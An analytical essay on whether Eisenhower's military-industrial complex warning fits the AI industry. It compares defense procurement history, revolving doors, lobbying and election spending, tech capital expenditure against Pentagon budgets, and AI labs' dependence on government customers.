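# How well Eisenhower's military-industrial complex analogy fits the AI industry

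## What Eisenhower warned against

The military-industrial complex is President Dwight D. Eisenhower's name for the armed forces and the arms industry, seen as a joint interest able to sway public policy. He used the phrase once, on 17 January 1961, in a televised farewell three days before he left office. Writers and politicians have since applied it to artificial intelligence, including the frontier labs that train the most capable models, the cloud providers that rent out computing from their data centers, and the chip makers. Joe Biden adapted it to "tech-industrial complex" in his own farewell in January 2025. Most people who quote Eisenhower quote a single sentence, but how well the comparison fits depends on what he was describing.

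### The text of the address

Eisenhower and his staff spent a long time on the speech. The papers in the Eisenhower Library's *Farewell Address* collection begin with a memo from May 1959, twenty months before the broadcast, and include a late draft with handwritten edits by his brother Milton.

In the transcript on the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* page, Eisenhower says that the United States had no armaments industry until World War II, and that makers of plowshares could make swords when needed. The Cold War had ended that arrangement. The country had "been compelled to create a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions", and he called the need for it imperative. But he worried about the combination of a huge standing military and a large arms industry, which was new in American experience and whose influence reached every statehouse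 and federal office. This worry led to his famous warning to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

Eisenhower's word "unwarranted" implies that some influence is warranted, since people who know what a missile can do should have a say in whether to buy it. "Unsought" means that the influence can arise without anyone plotting to gain it. *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury 2024), a doctoral thesis on the military-industrial complex, similarly argues that the complex's effects emerge from many actors following their own incentives, and that the waste and the gaps in capability are evidence that no one drew up a plan.

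Eisenhower gave two more warnings, both about research. He said that research had become formal and expensive, and that the federal government paid for or directed a growing share of it, so that a government contract was "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". Federal jobs, project allocations and money could therefore come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also warned of an "equal and opposite" danger that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite", presumably because officials cannot judge the advice they get. He gave no example of this second danger and did not explain how it would come about. Unlike the warning about the arms industry, it does not depend on weapons or a military customer, so it could apply even to an AI company that sells mainly to civilians.

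His remedies were thin. He asked for "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" and for balance, a word he used seven times in one paragraph.

### How the arms sector worked

National defense took 9.3 percent of gross domestic product in fiscal 1960, a little over half of the 17.8 percent that went to all federal spending, according to the Treasury and budget office figures in *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*. Defense spending reached $47 billion in 1961, according to Macmillan's *National Defense Spending, 1940–1965*. The Department of Defense reported about 3.7 million active-duty troops and civilian employees in March 1961, not counting workers in private industry. The aerospace industry gives some idea of the scale of the private side, though its totals include civilian airliners as well as bombers. It had 644,000 workers at the end of 1960, according to the Aerospace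 Industries Association's *Aircraft Facts and Figures 61* (1961), and sales that year of $17.3 billion, or 3.4 percent of gross national product, according to the association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1966* (1966).

Nearly everything peculiar about the defense sector follows from its having one customer, a situation economists call a monopsony. In their 1999 article *The Defense Monopoly*, Sapolsky and Gholz point out that this buyer was stronger than an ordinary monopsonist because it was also the state, so contractors needed its permission, and often its help, to sell abroad. Before the Cold War, government arsenals designed many of the weapons, and private firms supplemented them in wartime, then returned to civilian work. Eisenhower's claim that the country had "no armaments industry" is true only if one leaves out the arsenals. After 1945 the firms stayed in the weapons business,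 because the armed services found them more responsive than the arsenals and better at attracting scientists. When budgets fell after Korea and Vietnam, the government closed its own arsenals and shipyards to protect the contractors' funding. The skill of building weapons moved to a few private companies, the prime contractors, each of which took on a whole weapon or system and hired the subcontractors.

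The government usually paid for new weapons through cost-plus contracts, which repay the supplier's costs and add a fee. This made sense because nobody could know in advance what a missile that did not yet exist would cost, and a fixed price might bankrupt the supplier. Suppose the estimate is $100 million. Under a fixed price of $108 million, the contractor makes $8 million if the estimate holds and loses $12 million if the cost reaches $120 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $8 million, it makes $8 million in both cases, and in the second the taxpayer pays $128 million. The government carries the risk of overruns, and the contractor has much less reason to economize.

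Washington had also paid for many of the factories. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group that opposes the arrangement, the government financed about two-thirds of the investment during World War II, and the hundred largest contractors received about two-thirds of the awards. The foundation quotes Elberton Smith, the army's official historian of the mobilization, who described how an arm's-length business relationship became "an undefined but intimate" one. By 1960 the government covered less of the expense. The Aerospace Industries Association complained that its members had had to fund almost $2 billion of new facilities themselves in five years, though as a trade association it had an interest in complaining.

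Secrecy prevented voters and most members of Congress from checking classified programs in the ordinary way, by comparing their price with their results. But they could see the jobs that contracts and subcontracts created in many congressional districts.

### From dependence to influence

The aircraft makers' troubles after World War II show how a supplier that depends on public money can come to steer public policy, though one would expect the government to control the supplier.

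Most manufacturers went back to civilian goods in 1945, but the aircraft companies could not find enough civilian demand, and several were close to failure. *Survival in the Air Age*, a study of the episode, describes how their representatives asked Washington for help. In 1947–48, a presidential commission called the Finletter Commission recommended large emergency military appropriations to keep the industry alive, and Congress passed them easily. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, reports that the commission also accepted the Air Force's views on strategy and proposed buying aircraft at a rate meant to sustain the manufacturers and provide a base for mobilization.

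Here the manufacturers' need for orders was a consideration from the start, whereas in a textbook, strategy determines the forces and the forces determine the orders. This was not obviously wrong, since a country that might have to build bombers quickly has a real interest in keeping bomber factories open. But outsiders find it very hard to tell whether an appeal to the "industrial base" is warranted, and the people best placed to judge work for the Air Force or the companies.

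Once a sector is on this footing, several things keep it there. The government closes its own arsenals, so it and the firms come to depend on each other. *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a Mercatus Center paper, draws on public choice economics to point out that a contract's gains go to a few parties while everybody shares the costs. A billion-dollar program in 1960 cost each of some 180 million Americans less than six dollars, too little to justify lobbying against it, but it might be the contractor's entire business. Officers retire into jobs with the companies they used to supervise, and legislators want to protect the payrolls in their districts. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* treats the permanent arms industry as a by-product of all these parties pursuing separate goals. Estimates of the enemy's strength also come from within this group, which is why people still bring up the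 "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that much of Washington believed in around 1960.

The strong form of the theory holds that these domestic interests drive arms policy more than any foreign threat does. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973) examines this version and also reports an extension by the sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills thought the Soviet Union had its own complex of officers, managers of state arms plants and party officials, and that the two complexes shared an interest in keeping the conflict going.

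### The case of Curtiss-Wright

If size and dependence give a contractor influence, a large enough contractor should be safe. The political scientist Eugene Gholz tested that expectation in a 2000 study of the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. He and Sapolsky had given a short version of the study in *The Defense Monopoly*.

Curtiss-Wright built 29,269 airplanes and 142,840 aircraft engines between 1940 and 1945, according to HistoryNet's *The Airplane Division of Curtiss-Wright Corporation*, and was the country's second-largest manufacturing firm at the end of the war. It finished its last airframe, a prototype jet fighter, in early 1948. It dismissed its aircraft engineers in 1950 and closed its last aircraft assembly plant in March 1951, during the Korean War, when the industry was receiving large sums from the military. Sapolsky and Gholz attribute this decline to the company's customers. The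 company kept demanding larger subsidies, the Air Force and the Navy decided that it did not deserve new prime contracts, and from then on it came third or fourth in every development competition it entered. *The Jetmakers* gives more weight to the company's own caution. In both accounts the company failed despite its size, but they differ on whether it lost to ordinary competition because its designs were poor or lost because it had annoyed a monopsonist, the Air Force.

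Pratt & Whitney, which had taken much of the jet-engine business that Curtiss-Wright wanted, also suffered badly in the early 1980s after it rebuffed an Air Force request to make the F-16 fighter's engines more reliable. By contrast, *The Jetmakers* recounts that the aircraft maker Martin received a government loan of $8 million when it could not get private credit in its crisis of 1947–49. Lockheed fared rather well too, according to Slate's *The Lockheed Redemption* (1997), even though nine of the eleven books on the company in Yale's library catalogue were cross-referenced under bribery, corruption or the military-industrial complex.

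The study refutes the claim that a big contractor can compel the Pentagon to keep giving it contracts, but it barely affects the claim about the sector as a whole. The jet-engine contracts that Curtiss-Wright lost went mostly to Pratt & Whitney, and taxpayers saved nothing. The industry that the Finletter Commission had set out to rescue survived. Eisenhower's complex also included the military, so when the Air Force punishes a supplier, one half of the complex is disciplining the other, and the public's position doesn't change.

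Budgets are better evidence against the theory at the level of the sector. Defense spending fell from about 14 percent of GDP in 1953 to 9.3 percent in Eisenhower's last years, and from 9.4 percent in 1968 to 4.7 percent a decade later. Economic growth explains part of the decline, but aerospace employment also dropped by more than a quarter between 1957 and the end of 1960, just before the speech, which a complex that dictated policy would hardly have allowed. In a later article, *The Many Lines of Defense*, Gholz and Sapolsky describe weapons buying as a shifting balance among companies, military services and legislators, and reject the views that strategy alone or a unified complex determines it.

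They had also noticed that while the Soviet threat was serious, Congress largely deferred to the services, which could let a contractor go under. When the threat faded, Congress put jobs in members' districts first. In 1999 every military aircraft line, major private warship yard and military helicopter line that had been open at the end of the Cold War was still producing. This evidence suggests that a dangerous rival enlarges the arms budget but also strengthens the government's position against any particular contractor.

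### A warning, or a defense of defense?

Some readers think critics have misused the speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The “Military-Industrial Complex” Myth* (2004) argued that Eisenhower's larger point was that a standing arms industry was necessary, and that he regarded the complex as "vital, not insidious". The magazine belongs to an association that exists to support the Air Force, but the speech partly backs its argument. Eisenhower said the country had been "compelled" to create the industry and called the need for it "imperative", and he blamed the Cold War on a hostile ideology rather than on arms makers. CSBA's *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from a Washington defense think tank, likewise calls a large peacetime industry more or less unavoidable after the invasion of South Korea in 1950. Salisbury finds that writers nearly always use the term as a pejorative, often to voice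 other complaints, especially during the Vietnam War and the wars after 2001.

"Vital, not insidious" is still an overstatement. Eisenhower applied the word "vital" to the military establishment. He called the need for the new combination of military and arms industry imperative, but in the next sentence he warned of its "grave implications". Later in the address he also called disarmament imperative, and confessed to "a definite sense of disappointment" at how little he had achieved there. The magazine's extract stops before that passage. According to Teaching American History's *Eisenhower and the Origins of the “Military-Industrial Complex”*, his diary and letters show that he thought military spending "sterile" and feared that it would crowd out schools and infrastructure. He believed both that the country needed the arms industry and that the industry was dangerous.

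### Four questions to put to AI

A comparison with AI has to begin with who pays. In 1961 taxpayers did, through cost-plus contracts and often for the factory too, and the firms lobbied because they depended on that money. The second question is who buys, since a company can raise its capital privately and still depend on government orders, or take public money and sell to everyone. The third is who can compel whom. The Pentagon could ruin Curtiss-Wright by ceasing to order from it, but that threat works only on a firm with nowhere else to sell. The fourth is whether a foreign rival mainly gives the companies an argument for money and light regulation or gives the state a reason to control them more closely. The Soviet Union seems to have done some of both.

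## Three views of the analogy

Writers who compare AI to the arms industry of 1961 disagree about whether the government influences AI companies or the reverse. Some think the companies are turning into arms contractors. Others think the government now depends on the companies, which makes private power the danger. There is also a good case that the comparison fails altogether, because AI developed in civilian markets.

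### AI companies as the new contractors

In an October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, the Biden administration told the Pentagon and other agencies to adopt the most advanced models and help American companies build them. A few weeks later, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) argued in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* that the memorandum would create the misplaced power Eisenhower had feared.

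Frazier put the cost of training Google's Gemini at more than $100 million and thought the cost of training frontier models might be growing 2.4 times a year. Only a handful of companies can pay that, so faster procurement favors the labs that already have a model to sell, and the agencies come to rely on them. He cited Boeing as a warning. It held only 3.3 percent of US defense contracts but was one of three companies competing to launch national security satellites, so Congress had to think about what to do if it went bankrupt. He also expected military demand to delay lifesaving uses of AI, such as self-driving cars. He wanted the government to buy from more labs, seek de-escalation with China, and use only thoroughly tested models, even if they were slightly less advanced.

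President Trump has since scrapped the executive order under which Biden issued the memorandum, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Repealing an order does not automatically cancel a memorandum issued under it, and Frazier had guessed that the policy would outlast the memorandum. He was right about military buying. In 2025 the Pentagon signed $200 million deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as the libertarian magazine Reason notes. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others agreed to put their AI on classified networks. His prediction that a few labs would shut out the rest looks weaker, since the 2026 group included a fairly new company, Reflection AI. But one of Reflection's investors is a fund in which the president's son is a partner, so its inclusion is probably not the kind of competition Frazier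 meant.

The journalist Sharon Weinberger goes further in her 2026 book *Valley of Death*. According to Reason, she argues that commercial technology companies and the military-industrial complex have transformed each other. Entrepreneurs now plan around taxpayer-funded contracts, and the contracts go to billionaires who operate in both the commercial and military markets. A venture capitalist told her that five years ago all his drone companies were trying to sell delivery drones to Walmart, and that they now get 90 percent of their revenue from the military. The aircraft makers of 1947 also turned to the military when civilian demand fell short. But OpenAI and Google are in a very different position from a drone startup with no civilian buyers, so her best example is weak evidence about the frontier labs.

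William Hartung and Stephen Semler give figures for the military-industrial complex as a whole in a study for Brown University's Costs of War Project and the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy. Hartung writes in Foreign Policy In Focus that private firms received 54 percent of the Pentagon's $4.4 trillion in discretionary spending from 2020 to 2024. The share was 41 percent in the 1990s, according to Fortune (2026). Hartung gives the 2020–2024 total for the five largest prime contractors as $791 billion, but his figures for each company, including $313 billion for Lockheed Martin, add up to about $770 billion.

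Hartung regards companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, as competing with the old contractors for the same money. He agrees with the newer companies' complaints about the old contractors' overruns and pork-barrel politics, but he doubts their solution, because promises of cheap miracle weapons have disappointed since Vietnam. He thinks a fight between the two groups could weaken both, unless Washington avoids the fight by funding everything they both want.

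Eisenhower's complex is still large, but most of the money goes to companies that do not build frontier models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine AI firms that had won recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a winner. The Pentagon earmarked $5.8 billion for them in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of its budget of nearly $1 trillion.

### The evidence on influence

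A small share of the budget does not rule out influence, and one way to look for it is to follow people's careers. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) maps links between the two congressional armed services committees and more than 100 defense contractors, consultants and lobbyists. According to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*, the study names 21 former committee members and 10 former senior staffers who became contractors or lobbyists for military firms in the past decade. Former congressman Mike Gallagher is now an executive at Palantir, and Christian Brose, a former Republican staff director of the Senate committee, is chief strategy officer of Anduril.

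Mecklin told Responsible Statecraft that the study was the most direct explanation he had seen of why the defense budget always goes up. But a count of career moves does not show that any of the 31 acted differently in office because a job was waiting, and the budget does not always go up: it was cut after Vietnam. The individual cases are more convincing. Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, sits on a commission that advises Congress on the Navy's future and will test ideas such as wider use of unmanned vessels. He is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes such vessels.

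People also move from industry into government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists a deputy defense secretary who co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors, and an under secretary of the Army who came from Anduril. The Army has also sworn in four current or former executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as officers.

The companies also got purchasing rules they wanted. Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt all urged the Pentagon to make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard federal contracting rules. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, worth $18 billion that year, and a 2025 directive made them a preferred way to buy software. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did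 not know how many of these agreements it had signed or what they were worth. Much of the push came from inside the Pentagon, so the episode fits Eisenhower's notion of "unsought" influence rather well, even though it looks like capture. Lauren Dailey, a buyer in the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office, worked out how to use the agreements for this purpose because the ordinary rules were driving companies away.

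Lobbying budgets have grown quickly. Eleven large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent in a year, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago. The watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that they spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

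POGO's *Top Military Contractors Poised to Profit From $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget* (2026) counted about $21.2 million in lobbying spending by six leading military contractors. Lobbying reports cover at least three months, so the contractors spent at most about as much per quarter as the technology group, which spent $20 million from January to March according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The two groups want different things, though. Meta, for instance, sought immunity from lawsuits over child safety, according to Issue One. The nine AI firms that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied spent $7.7 million on lobbying about defense, up from about $650,000 a decade earlier.

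The contrast is sharper in election spending. AI super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The political committees of the five big prime contractors gave $7.7 million to campaigns and $6.2 million to other committees, according to federal filings tallied in *Who spends election money on defense spending and war policy?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026). *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (Military Times, 2026) notes that newer firms such as Anduril also give to members of Congress.

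The prime contractors spread their money over 437 candidates, averaging less than $18,000 each, and favored members of the committees that write the Pentagon's budget. Almost nobody spent against them, and the arms control side in the tracker spent only about $5,000.

AI industry donors funded opposing sides in the midterms. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In one New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then grew cautious. *AI Tried to Buy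 the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), written days before the vote, reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

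The AI industry spent more than five times as much on the election as the prime contractors did and seems to have got less for it. The contractors all want a larger Pentagon budget, and the voters who pay for it hardly notice the cost. AI companies disagree about regulation, and voters care about AI. The frontier labs therefore lack a joint interest on regulation, which was part of what Eisenhower described.

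### A technology built for civilians

The case against the analogy begins with AI's commercial origins. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis in law, Bowne (2023) observes that national security needs and federal money produced most military technologies, whereas commercial industry has mainly paid for AI and developed it for civilian use. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about the Pentagon as a customer. They found it attractive despite its contract law and purchasing procedures, which he counts among the biggest obstacles to working with it. He recommends quick, negotiated contracts that allow the product to be revised during the work. His "optimal buyer theory" explains how the Pentagon can attract AI firms, something the Air Force never had to do with Curtiss-Wright.

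Bowne writes about procurement, so the argument against Eisenhower's analogy is an inference from such facts. A company that sells mostly to civilians has much less reason to shape the defense budget than the arms makers of 1961 had, and the Pentagon has much less influence over it. Dailey, the Pentagon buyer, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley her department was "not even an important minority buyer". The traditional contractors do not control the technology either, and Anduril was founded on the argument that they cannot master the software. Even the military's AI tools are often close to the consumer product. An official told CNN that what US Special Operations Command has is "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a remark that Reason repeats. On this evidence, an AI company resembles Eisenhower's maker of plowshares who could also make swords.

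The best reply is that an industry's origins do not fix its future. Silicon Valley grew on defense contracts, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made chips for the military, and the next generation of companies did not turn to consumers until the 1990s. Weinberger attributes that shift more to money than to ideology, according to the summary of *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (Weinberger and Panter, 2026), a podcast discussion of her book. If she is right, money could also reverse it. Google let its contract for Project Maven, an early military AI program, lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018, then dropped its ban on weapons uses in 2025. Bowne's own finding that AI firms like the Pentagon as a customer also suggests they would take more of its business on better terms.

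### A government that depends on its suppliers

Biden's warning of 15 January 2025 was about private wealth. He said that an "oligarchy" of extreme wealth and influence was taking shape, and that he was as concerned about a tech-industrial complex as Eisenhower had been about the military one. As context for the speech, Miller, Megerian and Long (2025) report in *Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy ‘oligarchy’* that Elon Musk had spent more than $100 million to help elect Trump, Biden's successor, and that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had given to the inauguration. Biden proposed remedies including higher taxes on billionaires, an end to hidden campaign money and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. None of them concerned weapons or contracts. Because he left the military out of his argument, he explained how rich men get the government's attention but not why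 the government could not do without them.

Weinberger and Panter ask what happens when the military depends on technologies it does not own, using the Pentagon's disputes with SpaceX and Anthropic as cases. The maker of a commercial AI model owns it, keeps improving it for other customers, and can set conditions on its use. This is compatible with Weinberger's claim that the two sectors have transformed each other, since a company can want the Pentagon's money and still own technology the Pentagon cannot replace.

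Eisenhower's warning about a scientific-technological elite fits the AI industry better than his warning about arms makers, and some of the experts now advising the government also sell the technology. Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's AI advisory council, according to Issue One. Schmidt chaired a national commission that pressed for faster military adoption of AI while he was investing in AI startups.

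Officials now also take advice from AI itself. According to CNN, as cited by Reason, someone at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to write a report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces nearly attacked the ship before they found that the chatbot had misled its user. The officials had trouble judging what they were told even though nobody was lobbying them.

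The think tank ITIF, which favors light regulation of technology, responded to Biden within days. Its *After Biden’s “Tech-Industrial Complex” Warning, Trump Has an Opportunity* treats the phrase as another case of politicians demonizing a successful industry. ITIF argues that executives should talk to every incoming administration and says nobody objected when President Obama dined with Steve Jobs, Zuckerberg and Schmidt. It credits light regulation since the 1990s with making the United States the leader of the internet economy, and says tech companies employ Americans in well-paid jobs and invest in research. In its view, they moved toward Trump because Biden's officials had sued Google, Apple and Amazon and had done little to protect them from European fines.

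Those lawsuits are the strongest part of ITIF's reply, because a government that the companies had captured would hardly have brought them, but ITIF uses them only to explain why executives changed sides. The point about Obama's dinners is weaker, because it shows that both parties have been close to the industry, which is roughly what Biden was worried about. ITIF also wants Washington to act as the industry's "enforcer" against foreign regulators. That would give the companies a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is president, much as arms makers needed the government's help to sell abroad. ITIF doesn't address Weinberger's problem, since even a well-run, patriotic and popular company could own something the military cannot do without.

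### Where the views part

The views differ first on where the companies' money comes from. Frazier's argument, and Weinberger's about the drone makers, are strongest if government purchases determine which firms grow. If private investors and civilian customers pay for nearly everything, the old reason for seeking influence over the defense budget mostly disappears, though the companies still have many other reasons to lobby.

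They also disagree about who can compel whom. A lab with enough civilian customers could survive losing the Pentagon's orders, which Curtiss-Wright's aircraft business could not. Such a lab could therefore refuse the Pentagon's terms, unless the government can hurt it in some other way.

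## Who pays for AI and who buys it

Private capital now dwarfs some parts of the defense budget but not the budget as a whole, although people who think the analogy fails often say that it does.

### Capital spending and the defense budget

In late October 2026, Amazon expected its capital expenditure for the year (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips) to be about $220 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, expected $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

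The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) puts the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, at $1,009.1 billion. The midpoint of the companies' spending guidance is $730 billion. That is an extraordinary amount for four companies to spend, though still only 72 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

The claim holds up better if the comparison is limited to the part of the Pentagon's budget that resembles capital expenditure. More than half of the budget goes to pay, fuel, health care, maintenance and similar costs. Weapons procurement and military research came to $428.6 billion in fiscal 2026, and the four companies are spending 1.7 times as much. The Pentagon requested far less for AI and autonomy, $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

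| Pentagon budget | Amount | Four companies' $730 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, total | $1,009.1 billion | 0.72 |
| Fiscal 2026, procurement and research | $428.6 billion | 1.7 |
| Fiscal 2026 request, AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 54 |
| Fiscal 2027 request, total | $1,450 billion | 0.50 |
| Fiscal 2027 request, procurement and research | $756.8 billion | 0.96 |
| Fiscal 2027 request, AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 12 |

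The 2027 rows compare next year's military budget with this year's private spending, so they probably understate how much the companies will spend relative to the military. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, which would be 69 percent of the Pentagon's request and close to this year's ratio.

The Pentagon wants more than half of the requested money to go to procurement and research, compared with 43.2 percent in 1984 under Reagan, according to the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026). But Congress may not grant the request. Of the total, $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In June, Senate appropriators doubted that another such bill for defense would pass, according to Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill provides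 nearly $1.1 trillion, including $488.6 billion for procurement and research, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. In October the Pentagon was still running on stopgap funding, which threatened to delay more than 150 new programs, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

The AI money is especially at risk. Of the $58.5 billion requested, the $46 billion for what the Pentagon calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal" depends entirely on reconciliation. Without the arsenal, the AI request falls to $12.5 billion. One part of the arsenal plan, a $4.2 billion line for buying AI infrastructure, had received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

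The private figure of $730 billion also overstates spending on AI in the United States, because it includes data centers abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's share, for example, covers warehouses as well as computing. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, or about 65 percent (Fitzgerald writes 73 percent, but his figures don't support it). The guidance doesn't include a total for AI in the United States. If that total were 59 percent of the $730 billion, it would equal the Pentagon's procurement and research budget for 2026. Just 8 percent would match the enlarged AI request. So private spending on AI is certainly far larger than the Pentagon's, and it probably exceeds what the Pentagon spends on weapons and research of every kind.

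The guidance also leaves out the money investors put into the frontier labs. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors by March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). A later round raised $65 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. That is more than the Pentagon's whole AI request for 2027. Adding these sums to the $730 billion would count some of the money twice, because the labs spend much of what they raise renting data centers that the cloud providers build.

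### Eisenhower's own yardstick

Eisenhower said in his farewell address that the country spent more each year on military security than "the net income of all United States corporations".

Eisenhower was right that the country spent more on its military than its corporations earned. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts national defense spending in 1960 at $44.3 billion (*Government current expenditures*, 2026) and corporate profits after tax at $32.0 billion (*Corporate profits*, 2026), so defense came to 139 percent of profits. In 2024 the figures were $855.6 billion and $3,498.8 billion, or 24 percent. The bureau's narrower measure of profits (*Corporate business*, 2026) gives 154 percent for 1960 and 28 percent for 2024. The defense series leaves out investment, so all these ratios are somewhat low, but the Pentagon's entire budget for fiscal 2026 would still be only 29 percent of profits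 in 2025.

Defense's smaller share of GDP explains only part of this fall. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts that share at 9.3 percent in fiscal 1960 and 3.22 percent under the committee's bill. The rest comes from profits, which have roughly doubled relative to the economy. The four companies' capital expenditure for 2026 equals about 21 percent of all corporate profits in 2025, which makes them almost as large an undertaking as the military by Eisenhower's measure.

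The federal government's share of American research and development funding has also fallen, from about two-thirds in the mid-1960s to a little under a fifth in recent years, according to National Science Foundation surveys. The government remains the largest funder of basic research, so Eisenhower's fear that federal money would dominate the scholars still has some force in universities, but it has much less in AI. The Pentagon asked for $2.2 billion for AI research in 2027, and it plans to save money elsewhere by dropping research that is "likely to receive commercial funding". Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter alone was $51.4 billion. Most of that is not research spending, but it buys the computers that AI researchers need. A scholar who wants to work with the largest models now has more reason to please a company than a federal agency.

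### The labs' customers

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three other labs each had a cap of $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an account of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The cap is 1.2 percent of that revenue, and even this overstates the Pentagon's importance, because the cap covers the whole contract rather than six months and the Pentagon did not have to spend the full amount.

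Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion, and the contract's cap equaled about a sixth of that. At that size, the company had some reason to fear losing the Pentagon's business. A year later, losing the contract itself would barely have reduced its revenue.

Anthropic depends on other companies. Its five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so on average each was worth far more to it than the Pentagon. Nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Some of the buyers in those marketplaces may be government agencies, so the state may buy more from Anthropic than the agreement covers. Still, a cloud provider is more likely than the Pentagon to be able to hurt Anthropic the way the Air Force hurt Curtiss-Wright by withholding orders.

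The Pentagon also avoids depending on one lab. Its GenAI.mil platform gives the whole department access to commercial models from several companies, and the department says it plans to test models continually and drop those that perform badly. This is closer to how a large bank buys software than to how the Air Force bought bombers. The Pentagon and the labs are less dependent on each other than the Pentagon and its prime contractors were, so the usual dangers of monopsony are mild here.

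### Clouds and chips

Federal business is a small part of the cloud providers' sales too. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in December 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion and runs to 2028. Spread evenly, that is about $1.6 billion a year, shared by four companies. Amazon's cloud division alone had sales of about $108 billion in 2024. Intelligence agencies and civilian departments have separate contracts, which raise the federal share, but private demand clearly drives the growth. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48 percent.

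The chip industry best supports the view that government demand lies behind the AI industry. In 1962 the military and the space program bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, for uses such as the guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. They paid about $50 per circuit because they badly needed small, light and reliable electronics. Their orders let manufacturers increase production and learn to make circuits more cheaply. By 1968 the average price had fallen to just over $2, makers of civilian computers could afford the chips, and the military's share of output had dropped to just over a third.

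So the industry outgrew its first customer within a decade. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, never had such a customer. It grew by selling graphics cards for video games and now sells mostly to data centers. The Pentagon describes the chips it needs as "high-mix, low-volume", meaning many different types in small quantities. Such orders are unattractive to a manufacturer whose other customers want millions of the same part.

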